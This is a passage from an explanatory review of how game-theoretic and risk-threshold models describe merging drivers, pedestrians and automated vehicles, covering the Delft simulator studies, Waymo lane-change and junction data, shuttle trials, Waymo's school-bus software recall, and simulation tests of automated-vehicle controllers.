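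One compromise is to let the car edge forward but make it brake before it touches anyone. The charity DeafblindUK said it would accept the idea only on this condition. The 2026 trial came close to this, but a human operator, rather than an automatic brake, stopped the vehicle. Soni and Fox had to hide pedestrians from the vehicle's obstacle detection so that it would drive towards them, which they describe as a severe risk without the handle. Most participants still gave way, so a car may not need to be dangerous to make people yield. But the three who tested the operator found that he always stopped, and people who use a street regularly would have far more than 20 crossings to learn this.

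## Do merging drivers behave like players? A simulator test

Soni and Fox compared Sequential Chicken with real pedestrians, but players in that game have only two speeds, so it can't show in any detail how a person yields. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) put pairs of drivers at Delft University of Technology on a simulated collision course where neither had priority, and recorded how they used the pedals. They conclude that drivers do not continuously maximise an expected payoff, although many game models of driving assume they do.

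### Nine pairs, 990 merges

Each of the 18 participants watched a screen showing a top-down view of two roads merging into one. Both cars started in a tunnel, where the drivers could see them but not control them. Once both cars were out, the merge point was about 50 metres away, or 5 seconds at the starting speed of roughly 10 metres per second. The drivers had an accelerator and a brake but didn't need to steer.

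The two drivers in a pair sat in the same room with a screen between them and wore noise-cancelling headphones that played music, so they could communicate only through their cars' movements. The researchers told them to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. They also said that neither car had the right of way and that this was a scientific experiment, "not a game or a race". The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from the initial speed. A crash paused the simulation for 20 seconds, longer than a trial.

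These instructions created different payoffs from those in the game of chicken, because drivers gained nothing by arriving first. Speeding up to go first broke the instruction to keep a steady speed just as slowing down did, so each driver did best if the other changed speed.

In all 11 starting conditions, the cars would collide if both kept their speed, but one car could be due at the merge point 2 or 4 metres ahead of the other, or could be 0.8 metres per second faster. Each pair of drivers went through every condition 10 times in random order, for a total of 990 trials, and 28 of these ended in a collision. Collisions were most common when neither car was ahead or faster, with 5 in 90 trials.

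### The car in front usually goes first

In five conditions, the same driver went first in every collision-free trial, whichever pair was driving. A sixth condition had one exception, and in four others one driver went first in a large majority of trials. Only the condition with an even start came close to a 50/50 split.

Each extra metre by which a car was due to be ahead roughly tripled its odds of going first. A higher speed lowered those odds. When two cars were due at the merge point together, the faster one left the tunnel about 4 metres behind the other, and the driver behind usually gave way.

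Siebinga and colleagues also measured how long the cars stayed on a collision course, given their current speeds. The median time was longest for the even start and shortest when the cars were equally fast and one was due to arrive ahead. Conflicts in which the cars differed only in speed also took a long time to resolve.

Position thus acted as a priority rule, because both drivers could see who was in front and used this to settle on one of the two possible orders. In most trials without a collision, one driver began by accelerating and the other by braking, often as soon as they gained control, so they had apparently formed matching expectations in the tunnel. Each pair drove 110 trials together and so, unlike strangers on a road, had plenty of time to develop a convention.

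Part of the result has a simpler explanation than strategic reasoning. A car due to arrive 4 metres ahead needs only another half metre to clear the other car, which is 4.5 metres long. For the other car to go first, the two would have to shift by 8.5 metres relative to each other. Anyone who dislikes changing speed would therefore choose the smaller shift.

The conditions in which the cars would have reached the merge point at the same time but at different speeds are more informative. Either order then requires a shift of 4.5 metres, and if the faster car went first, its driver wouldn't have to slow down behind the other one. Yet the slower car, which was in front at the tunnel exit, went first in a large majority of these trials. This would be hard to explain with a model that only minimises changes of speed.

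Because the starting position mattered so much, Siebinga and colleagues warn against inferring drivers' character from road recordings. An earlier analysis of congested highways labelled drivers "rude" if they passed a merging car and "courteous" if they let it in, but some of the "rude" drivers may simply have been ahead.

### Triangles instead of curves

Many of the Delft drivers' graphs of speed over time were triangular, with a straight rise, a sharp corner and a straight fall. These drivers pressed a pedal to one level, held it there, and then switched to another.

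A driver who continuously maximised her payoff would adjust the pedal all the time, because the best response changes as the other car moves. Many models also penalise the squared difference between actual and desired speed, which produces smooth curves instead of straight lines. Siebinga and colleagues argue that the recordings also rule out drivers who continuously maximise with some random error, or who continuously accept anything close to the best. They suggest that drivers "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. A driver would pick a workable plan and stick to it until it stopped working.

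Siebinga and colleagues therefore advise caution in using game theory to predict how drivers behave. They still consider it valuable for finding the best decisions among rational agents, such as automated vehicles that communicate with one another.

The recordings are strong evidence against continuous adjustment but weaker evidence against game models. In Sarkar and colleagues' junction games, for example, drivers choose only once every 2 seconds, which is compatible with adjusting in steps. A modeller can also replace the squared penalty with another payoff formula and keep the game.

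A driver may also hold the pedal steady because making a new decision takes effort. Suppose each change of plan reduces a driver's payoff by 1 unit. She expects to lose 3 units if she continues and 2.5 under the best alternative. Changing would avoid 0.5 units of loss but take 1 unit of effort, so she holds the pedal steady. A second later, the other car still hasn't slowed, and she expects to lose 6 units by continuing and 3 under the best alternative, so she changes. Her speed graph has a sharp corner even though she has maximised her payoff throughout.

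Varying the stakes could help separate the two explanations. Suppose the penalty for straying from the initial speed doubled. A player for whom each decision takes a fixed effort should make corrections more often, because more of them would be worth that effort. A driver who changes plan only when the risk of a crash becomes unacceptable should act at about the same moments as before. The Delft experiment kept the stakes the same, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

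A game can also predict who yields even if it misrepresents how people move. The behavioural game that performed best in Kalantari and colleagues' Leeds experiment treats an encounter as a single decision and leaves out movement.

### Acting when the risk gets too high

The Delft group built a rival model, which Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, describe in full. Each simulated driver goes through the following steps:

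1. She plans a constant acceleration for the next 6 seconds.
2. She watches the other car's position, speed and acceleration, but judges its speed imperfectly.
3. From its last 4 seconds of movement, she forms a belief about where it will be. The belief is a range of positions with probabilities, and the range is wider if the car has behaved inconsistently.
4. She compares her plan with this belief. Her perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will collide.
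5. If the risk exceeds her upper threshold, she makes a new plan that brings it below her lower threshold. If it then stays below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, she considers the conflict over and returns to her initial speed.

The 18 drivers' upper thresholds range from about 0.49 to 0.74. A perceived risk of 0.5 means roughly that the cars' bumpers would just touch if both drivers carried on as they were, and the driver still has time to prevent this, so thresholds this high don't necessarily mean the drivers are reckless.

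The thresholds explain why one driver in a pair may make most of the adjustments. In the third pair, the left driver's upper threshold is 0.49 and the right driver's is 0.63. As the risk rises, the left driver acts first, which usually lowers the risk before it reaches the right driver's threshold. The real left driver in this pair did make most of the adjustments, while the right driver barely changed speed.

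Siebinga and colleagues write that their model does not assume rational drivers. But whenever a driver makes a new plan, she picks the acceleration that best balances accelerating gently against staying near her desired speed, within the limit on risk. The model departs more from game theory in how she predicts the other driver: she extrapolates his movement without considering what he wants or how he might respond to her. The model also has no discount factor γ. The driver considers possible collisions within the next 6 seconds and ignores anything later.

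Other models also combine optimising with occasional decisions. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the driver chooses a new plan only when surprising observations have added up to a threshold.

### How well the risk model fits

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, compared 990 simulated merges with the 990 human ones.

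| | Human drivers | Risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 28 | 29 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |
| Being due ahead | Makes going first more likely | Same effect |
| Being faster | Makes going first less likely | Same effect, but weaker |
| Shape of speed graphs | Straight lines with sharp corners | Same |
| Complete standstills | None | A few |

The model also reproduced how the time needed to resolve a conflict depends on the starting position and speed. On average, its simulated drivers deviated from their initial speed by 0.31 metres per second more than people did. Siebinga and colleagues attribute this to a few extreme trials. In some of them, one simulated driver sped up, then switched to braking just as the other began to brake in response, and one of them had to stop completely. When people misunderstood each other in this way, they either collided or recovered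 with smaller changes of speed.

The researchers set the thresholds using only each driver's change of speed in the first second after gaining control, so the later results, such as the gap and the order of merging, test the model to some extent. But they also tuned other values by hand to match the same experiment, and they didn't test the model on new drivers. The straight lines follow from the assumption that every plan has constant acceleration. The close match in the number of collisions is partly luck, because there were so few that a repeat of the experiment could easily produce ten more or ten fewer.

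The researchers also did not fit a game model to the same 990 trials. Their results show that a model without strategic reasoning can reproduce these merges, but they do not show that it does so better than a game model with infrequent decisions would.

### Right of way as a tolerance for risk

In the Delft experiment, neither driver had priority. *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework* (Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov, 2025) extends the risk model to a highway where cars in the main lane have the right of way. Merging drivers have an average risk threshold of 0.625 and main-lane drivers one of 0.65, so if both perceive the same risk, the merging driver usually acts first. If the merging driver doesn't act, the main-lane driver still does once the risk reaches the main-lane driver's threshold.

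This builds the norm into the model without a penalty for breaking it. In all but two of 900 simulated merges, the merging car changed lanes as planned towards the end of the merge lane. The model's values came from earlier studies or were adjusted until the behaviour resembled human data, so the simulations are more a demonstration of the model than a test of it.

The difference between the two thresholds may also be too small to represent a norm. Individual thresholds in the simulation vary so little that the merging driver tolerates more risk than the other driver in only about 4% of pairs. In the Delft experiment, the most and least tolerant drivers differed by 0.25, ten times the difference used to represent the right of way. The two models calculate risk somewhat differently, but if real drivers vary that much, individual differences in risk tolerance would often outweigh the right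 of way.

### Where game theory comes back in

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, asked which psychological mechanisms a model needs in order to reproduce how drivers and pedestrians negotiate. They started from five things that people are known to do:

- Drivers who don't intend to give way speed up.
- Drivers who do give way brake harder than necessary and stop well short of the crossing.
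- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that is yielding.
- Pedestrians also slow down before crossing in front of a car that isn't yielding, even when they have enough time.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a yielding car has fully stopped.

In the simplest version of the model, each party looks half a second ahead and values progress, comfort, avoiding a collision and following the priority rule. This version reproduced only the hesitation in front of a yielding car and the early start. Some versions in which each party also estimated the other's intentions reproduced the hesitation in front of a car that keeps going as well. None of these versions with a short horizon produced drivers who sped up to claim the road or stopped short to offer it.

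Those two behaviours appeared when the simulated driver both looked further ahead, discounting later payoffs exponentially, and considered how the pedestrian would respond to her. Suppose she is already braking enough to let him cross. If he hesitates, she will lose time waiting. Braking harder now makes crossing more attractive to him, so he clears the road sooner. Looking further ahead therefore made drivers signal more clearly that they were yielding and, when they didn't yield, speed up slightly.

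In the model, each party uses game-theoretic reasoning to estimate what the other will do, based on its own next move and how much the other would value each option given that move. Each party is more likely to choose better options but can make mistakes, and the two don't have to reach a Nash equilibrium. The model represents the right of way as a penalty for a driver who takes priority from a pedestrian.

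The model also had to include errors in visual perception. A pedestrian who expects a car slightly too early loses a little time, but one who expects it slightly too late could be hit. The simulated pedestrian therefore slows down when he is unsure, which explains why he hesitates in front of a car that keeps going.

The model's pedestrians matched the timing of real crossings only if they also combined successive observations and built up evidence before acting. Markkula and colleagues checked this against 7,200 trials in which 60 people decided when to cross a virtual road. When a car yielded, some crossed early and others waited until it had almost stopped. Only versions of the model with both mechanisms reproduced this pattern. The researchers then predicted well how the time gap and the zebra crossing affected who went first in the Leeds driver-pedestrian pairs, without fitting the model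 to those data.

These simulated road users change speed only when they estimate that doing so is better than carrying on by a set margin. They therefore adjust their speed in steps, even though they compare payoffs and reason about each other. This supports the objection that the triangular speed traces in the Delft experiment don't rule out drivers behaving like players in a game.

Siebinga and colleagues set out the framework behind the Delft risk model in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, where they take this work as further evidence that simple rational models are not enough. That is a fair reading, but the most successful version still includes a game. Markkula and colleagues add that entirely different mechanisms might explain the same behaviour. In some versions of their own model, the simulated road users also got stuck at a standstill.

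### Four ways for a model to be right

A model of an encounter can be right about who goes first, when the drivers act, how they move, or why they act as they do. Being right about one of these doesn't guarantee being right about the others.

| Level | What to compare | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes first | The order of passing | The behavioural game does well in Leeds, and the risk model does well in Delft |
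| When they act | The moment of starting, braking or resolving the conflict | The behavioural game does poorly, and the risk model reproduces the overall pattern |
| How they move | Speeds, pedal use and gaps | The risk model comes close on average but sometimes stops completely |
| Why they do it | Behaviour in circumstances the model has not met | Open |

The behavioural game is rated low for timing because Kalantari and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between how long the model took to reach a decision and how long pedestrians took to start crossing. A perfect correlation would be 1.

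*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) tested two language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as drivers in the Delft merging task. In each trial, two copies of the same model controlled one car each. Every second, each copy received a text description of the situation and returned a plan for accelerating or braking.

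| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 3.84 m | 9.28 m |
| Trials that ended in a collision | 2.8% | 25.5% | 0% |
| Trials in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53% | 43% | 95% |

Gemini's average gap was almost identical to the human one, but it crashed nine times as often. The average doesn't reflect these crashes because it excludes trials that ended in a collision. The human gap here is smaller than the 4.5 metres in the earlier comparison. Both figures come from the same experiment, so the two papers presumably calculate the gap differently. Gemini also reversed the effect of speed seen in human drivers, making the faster car more likely to go first.

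Which levels matter depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer estimating how long cars queue at a merge may need little more than who goes first and roughly when. Estimating how often an automated vehicle would crash also requires the movements, because a half-second delay at 10 metres per second shifts a car by 5 metres, more than a car length. The movements matter most in the rare encounters that nearly go wrong, such as even starts in which both drivers pick the same move. A model that correctly predicts the order of passing in 97% of merges may still be useless for estimating crashes if it is wrong about the other 3%.

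Why drivers give way matters once the automated vehicle behaves differently from the drivers in the data. In Delft, the driver behind usually gave way to the car in front. If she did so because she expected that car to keep going, she may stop giving way once she learns that an automated car always brakes. If she was only responding to its position and speed, she will still give way. Both explanations fit the Delft recordings, but they predict different crash rates for a very cautious automated car.

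## What people do around automated vehicles on public roads

Both drivers in the Delft experiment were human, but recordings from public roads also include automated vehicles. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) uses 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of 20-second clips that Waymo's robotaxis recorded in several US cities. It treats each lane change as a game between the driver changing lanes and the driver behind the gap.

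Both drivers were human in 5,397 of the recorded lane changes. A human moved in front of a Waymo in 1,706, and a Waymo moved in front of a human in 533. None involved two Waymos.

### Turning a lane change into a game

Chung and colleagues first used a clustering program, which groups similar cases, to divide the lane changers and the drivers behind them into two groups each. It compared lane changers on ten measures, such as duration and sideways speed, and the drivers behind on four measures of speed and acceleration. The researchers called one group in each role "cooperative" and the other "defective". Cooperative lane changers took 4.6 seconds on average and gained no speed, while defective ones took 3.6 seconds and gained 1.4 metres per second. Among the drivers behind, cooperative ones slowed by 5 metres per second, while defective ones sped up by 1.5.

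The label is doubtful for the driver behind. He may brake to make room, but he may also brake because someone cut him off or the light is red. Chung and colleagues accept that their terms are open to interpretation.

They then estimated payoffs. If both drivers defect, each gets 0. The payoffs for the other three combinations depend on 11 measurements from just before the lane change, such as speeds and gaps. A driver cooperates with probability

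1 / (1 + e^(−λ(C − D))).

Here C and D are the driver's expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting, given how likely the other player is to cooperate. The number λ measures how consistently the driver picks the better option, and when λ = 0 the driver picks either option with equal probability. The program searched for the payoffs and values of λ that made the recorded behaviour most likely. Game theorists call this solution a quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes and allow for each other's mistakes.

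The model has no discount factor and no term for the right of way, which can affect the payoffs only because the two roles have separate formulas.

For lane changes left out of the fitting, the model predicted the total number of cooperative drivers almost exactly, but it was less accurate on single encounters. The published success rates imply that it predicted the right pair of behaviours about 53% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common pair.

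### Humans cooperated slightly more with Waymos

The counts in the paper give these shares of cooperative drivers:

| | Human dealing with a human | Human dealing with a Waymo | Waymo dealing with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changing lanes** | 56.9% | 61.4% | 69.0% |
| **Behind the gap** | 25.5% | 32.5% | 33.1% |

Waymos cooperated more than humans in both roles. Humans also cooperated somewhat more with Waymos than with each other, whereas they would be expected to cooperate less if they were exploiting cautious cars. The differences between the two human columns are larger than chance would usually produce, but these raw shares are not adjusted for speed or gap size.

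Chung and colleagues also included only completed lane changes, so the recordings leave out the encounters that would matter most, in which a driver closed the gap and kept a Waymo out.

### Why chicken was rare

The researchers next checked whether each driver's payoffs formed a social dilemma, in which the driver does better if both cooperate than if both defect but still has a reason to defect.

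| Type of game | What the driver prefers | Drivers changing lanes | Drivers behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | To do whatever the other does, ideally cooperate | 180 | 413 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | To defect, whatever the other does | 85 | 381 |
| Chicken | To do the opposite of the other | 4 | 54 |
| No dilemma | Varies | 7,367 | 6,788 |

About 4% of lane changers and 11% of the drivers behind them faced a dilemma. Both drivers faced a dilemma in only 33 lane changes, all of them between humans.

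The game of chicken was rare, but that doesn't refute the models that start from it. Both drivers defected in 2,476 lane changes, almost a third of the total, but this meant only that one moved over briskly and the other didn't slow much, not that they crashed. The difficult question of who goes first had largely been settled before the game began.

The counts also depend on whether mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, which the drivers' choices can't show. In one example in the paper, a human changing lanes in front of another human gets a payoff of −0.03 if both cooperate and −0.43 if only he defects. Adding 1 to both payoffs wouldn't change his predicted behaviour, because his choice depends on the difference between them. But it would make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection, which has a payoff of 0, and turn a situation with no dilemma into a stag hunt. The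 fitting method penalises large values, but too weakly to rule out such a shift, so the 4% and 11% are partly products of the method.

### Cooperation that spreads by copying

Chung and colleagues then simulated repeated lane changes among 400 vehicles on a 20 × 20 grid, with 20%, 50% or 80% of them automated. Each vehicle either always cooperated or always defected. At the start, 51% of the automated vehicles and 42% of the human drivers cooperated, in line with the recordings.

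At each step, the program picked one recorded situation, and every vehicle played it with its neighbours in both roles. Each vehicle then compared its average payoff with that of a random neighbour of its own type. The better the neighbour had done, the more likely the vehicle was to copy it. The cars in Morales and colleagues' simulation copied successful norms in a similar way.

Overall cooperation rose over 200 steps regardless of the share of automated vehicles, and it rose most when they made up half of traffic. When each vehicle played with the largest number of neighbours, all 20 runs ended with everyone cooperating. But the automated vehicles' cooperation hardly changed when they made up only 20% of traffic and the program never reshuffled the grid.

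Only the starting shares and the situations come from recorded driving. The rise comes from the copying rule, and the 20-second clips are too short to show drivers learning. Real drivers can't see their neighbours' average payoffs. Waymo vehicles don't copy each other either, because the company chooses their software. Chung and colleagues also had to assume that an automated vehicle gets the same payoffs from meeting another automated vehicle as from meeting a human.

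The payoff problem matters even more here because a group of cooperators spreads if its members earn more than those in a group of defectors, and the recorded choices do not show which group earns more. The simulation shows that cooperation can grow under these payoffs and this rule, but it is not evidence that traffic will become more cooperative. Chung and colleagues present the study as a method and caution against drawing conclusions from this dataset because it contains inaccuracies.

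### Who goes first at junctions and crossings

In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) studied about 2,600 encounters at all-way stops, using recordings from Waymo and from Lyft, which tested automated cars in Palo Alto. They measured the time between the first car leaving the conflict point and the second car reaching it. The table gives the average time for cars whose paths crossed.

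| | Waymo recordings | Lyft recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Human after human | 4.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Automated car after human | 5.3 s | 7.4 s |
| Human after automated car | 3.8 s | 3.9 s |

The automated cars waited longer than human drivers, especially Lyft's. Rahmani and colleagues also estimated at each moment which car would arrive first if both kept their current speeds. Human drivers who went first had more often been projected to arrive second when the other car was a Lyft than when it was a Waymo. The researchers conclude that drivers took advantage of the more cautious car.

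Human drivers may have forced their way through, but a Lyft car could also have lost its lead by hesitating. If humans had forced their way through, the Lyft cars should have had to brake harder than human drivers in the same position. On average, they needed to brake slightly harder when paths crossed (0.65 against 0.61 metres per second squared) and slightly less hard when they merged (0.54 against 0.59). The study treats all approaches as having equal priority, so it doesn't show how often anyone went out of turn.

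Smaller experiments have also had mixed results. Chung and colleagues cite a field test in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps around automated cars than around human-driven ones. Rahmani and colleagues cite research in which only drivers who trusted the technology followed an automated car more closely.

The clearest sign that people change their behaviour around automated vehicles comes from Norway. *“Game over” for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?* reports surveys of pedestrians and cyclists in Oslo and Kongsberg, where slow automated shuttles ran in ordinary traffic. People at both sites tended to yield to the shuttles, but cyclists in Oslo became less considerate over time. *Video observation of encounters between the automated shuttles and other traffic participants* (Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau, 2021) examines 220 hours of video from an Oslo junction where traffic from the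 right has priority. In some of the 83 encounters it identifies, people took advantage of the shuttle's defensive driving.

However, De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022) observed in *Interact or counteract?* that the shuttles failed to give way at pedestrian crossings in 26% to 50% of encounters, depending on the site. When turning right, they failed to yield to cyclists going straight on in 38% of encounters. Pedestrians who wait for these shuttles may therefore be acting out of caution rather than courtesy.

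Evidence on whether pedestrians are more cautious around automated cars is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey of 493 people in Australia, in which respondents expressed a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*. They used near misses recorded in six US cities to train one simulated pedestrian on encounters with the automated test car and another on encounters with ordinary cars. The pedestrian trained on encounters with the automated car yielded more often and crossed more slowly.

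Neither result measures how often real pedestrians take priority. The survey records what people think they would do. Pu and colleagues' yielding rates come from simulated pedestrians, and the study's near-miss data leave out everyone who crossed without trouble.

The game models predict that people will push ahead of a vehicle that always yields. These studies don't really test that prediction, because the vehicles did not always yield. The shuttles often kept going, and Waymos behind a gap counted as cooperative only a third of the time, so people who had met these vehicles a few times had little reason to be certain they would stop. The minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala came closer to always yielding, and people did learn to take advantage of them.

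### Robotaxis that push ahead

Waymo has since made its cars less deferential. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that they used to wait if another car reached a stop sign at the same moment. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

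This fits the theory that a car that always gives way will get stuck. Bindley's examples suggest what the change looks like in practice. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. A pedestrian told her that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was no longer in front of it. These anecdotes don't show how often Waymos now go first or whether other road users yield to them more.

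Waymo reports that its vehicles have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure doesn't separate Waymo's old driving style from its new one. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

Regulators have acted mainly on how automated vehicles behave around school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus while it displays its stop signals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped bus. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

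In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes some of its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a conflict between two duties to yield. The cars had to stop for a school bus, but they were also designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, some that had stopped for a bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 resulting traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

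School officials in Austin reported at least three more incidents after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past the bus, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A model of who yields to whom would have to include the remote assistant as well as the software.

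### When people learn and the software changes

A model fitted to recorded encounters describes how people behave given what they believed about the vehicle at the time. Its predictions can fail once people learn more about the vehicle, even if their payoffs stay the same.

The pedestrian in the opening game of chicken would lose 1 second by waiting and the equivalent of 100 seconds in a crash, so she steps out only if she is more than 99% sure that the car will stop. If she uses a standard rule for learning from a run of successes, she estimates the chance of the car stopping next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing it stop n times without fail. She therefore waits until she has seen 99 stops and then starts stepping out. A model fitted to her earlier behaviour would predict that she always waits.

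Now suppose she has seen 200 stops when an update makes the car stop only 95% of the time. She now loses 5 seconds on average by stepping out, five times as much as by waiting. But even after the car fails to stop once, she estimates the chance that it will stop at 201/203, just above 99%, so she keeps stepping out. A real near miss would probably frighten her into lowering her estimate more than this rule does. The pedestrian in Bindley's article concluded from a single encounter that Waymo had changed the programming.

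Human drivers change their behavior at different times, whereas an update can change how thousands of robotaxis drive within weeks. What people have learned from one robotaxi is then wrong for all of them. The school bus fault shows that even the engineers may not foresee an update's effects.

The recordings used in the lane-changing study are already out of date. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, point out that the clips mostly reflect software from before 2021. They compared the clips with footage of driverless robotaxis that they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. The Phoenix cars' driving fell outside the range in the older clips, which contained too few short gaps between vehicles and too little hard braking.

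The comparison uses only 13 lane changes from Phoenix and 200 from the older clips. Zhang and colleagues note that the cities and recording methods also differed, so they can't attribute the gap to software alone. Their result is still a reason not to apply the cooperation rates from the lane-changing study to today's robotaxis.

To find out whether people are learning to exploit automated vehicles, researchers would have to film the same junctions for months, before and after a software update, and compare how people treat automated and human-driven cars there. They would also need to know which software version each car was running, and usually only the operator can tell them.

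## Testing a vehicle against simulated drivers who play games

Engineers want to find faults in an automated vehicle's software before they release it, and test drives alone would take too long. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the rate of fatal crashes among human drivers in the United States at about one per million hours. At 30 miles per hour, a test vehicle would need more than 30 million miles to show that it matches that rate, and it would have to repeat those miles after every change to its planning software. Engineers therefore first run the software in simulated traffic, where a game model can control the other drivers.

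### A road network of cautious and aggressive drivers

Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) tested two vehicle controllers in a simulated network of junctions without traffic lights, surrounded by level-k drivers (*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*). Level-k reasoning gives the simulated drivers different driving styles, whereas all drivers in the leader-follower model described earlier use the same kind of strategy.

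In Tian and colleagues' model, a level-0 driver plans as if every other car were standing still, which makes level-1 drivers cautious and level-2 drivers aggressive. The simulated traffic includes only level-1 and level-2 drivers, because experiments suggest most people reason at one of these levels.

Every quarter of a second, each driver chooses to hold speed, accelerate, brake, brake hard, or turn left or right. The driver plans four steps (one second) ahead and adds up the points from each step.

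| At each step | Points |
|---|---|
| The car's collision zone overlaps another car's | −1,000 |
| The car crosses the edge of the road | −500 |
| The wider safety margin overlaps another car's | −100 |
| The car enters an oncoming or wrong lane | −50 |
| Each metre left to the target lane | −5 |
| Each metre per second of speed | +1 |

None of the points concern the right of way, so whether a car yields depends on its level and on where the cars are. The discount factor γ is 0.8 per step, or 0.41 per second, but it has little influence on yielding. A collision at the last step of the one-second horizon still subtracts 512 points after discounting, while driving for that second at the top speed of 5 metres per second earns only about 56 points more than standing still. The short horizon matters more, because drivers ignore any collision more than a second away, and a car at top speed needs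 a full second to stop even if it brakes hard.

Calculating each level of reasoning for dozens of cars at every step would be slow, so Tian and colleagues trained a neural network in advance to reproduce the results. A network trained only on correct driving made small errors, drifted into situations its training had not covered and once failed to steer around the island of a roundabout. The researchers therefore let the network drive during training and added the correct choice to its training data whenever its own choice differed from the full calculation. The final network matched the full calculation in 97.8% of test cases.

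Two level-2 cars sometimes crash, and Tian and colleagues want the simulation to include such crashes. They argue that drivers who are aggressive but plan rationally can be a more realistic challenge than drivers who behave at random.

### Two controllers, and a distance to tune

The test network copies part of Los Angeles, with one four-way junction, one roundabout and two T-junctions on about 560 metres of road. The other cars were all level 1, all level 2, or an even random mixture. For each type of traffic and number of cars, the researchers ran 2,000 simulations and counted collisions and deadlocks. A collision meant that the tested car hit another car or the edge of the road. A deadlock meant that it avoided a collision but failed to get through within 300 seconds.

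One controller adapts to other drivers by estimating whether each is level 1 or level 2. When the two levels would act differently, it compares the other car's action with both and raises the probability of the closer match. If both levels start at 50%, one match raises the probability of that level to 62% and a second raises it to 69%. The controller then plans its best response to the more likely level.

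The other controller speeds up unless a car within 14 metres is on a path that crosses its vehicle's. In that case, it picks the acceleration that keeps its vehicle farthest from the nearest such car.

The adaptive controller did better overall. Its collisions and deadlocks increased with traffic, and were rarest among cautious drivers and most common among aggressive ones. The rule-based controller's collisions rose with traffic and then fell, but only because the car kept yielding and got stuck far more often, so counting collisions alone would make the fall look like an improvement.

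The comparison favours the adaptive controller, because the controller uses the same payoffs, actions and horizon as the simulated drivers, and its model includes both types of driver it can meet. Traffic built from a different model would be a harder test, as it was for the self-play policy that Distelzweig and colleagues tested among unfamiliar cars.

Individual failures can be more useful to engineers than the averages. In one run, the rule-based car stopped inside the roundabout for a car still far away. An aggressive driver on its left expected it to keep going, didn't slow down, and hit it. In another run, the adaptive car and a cautious driver each waited for the other at the entrance until the run counted as a deadlock. Tian and colleagues suggest the adaptive car should update its beliefs faster.

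They then tuned the 14-metre distance in traffic with 15 other cars. The penalty was 10 points for a collision, 5 for a deadlock, and 1/(average speed + 0.1) for a successful trip, which is 0.24 at 4 metres per second and 0.91 at 1 metre per second.

| Yielding distance | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 to 7.5 m | Good among cautious drivers, many collisions in the other traffic |
| 7.5 to 11 m | Worst in all three kinds of traffic |
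| 11.5 to 13 m | Good in all three |
| Longer | Many deadlocks |

An engineer who had tested only among cautious drivers might have chosen 7 metres, which is dangerous among aggressive ones. The choice also depends on how the tester weighs the failures. For example, one setting might lead to collisions in 2% of runs and deadlocks in 10%, and another to collisions in 5% and deadlocks in 2%. Leaving out speed, the penalties are 0.7 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the second ranks better despite having more than twice as many collisions. If a collision scored 100 points, the penalties would be 2.5 and 5.1, and the first would rank better.

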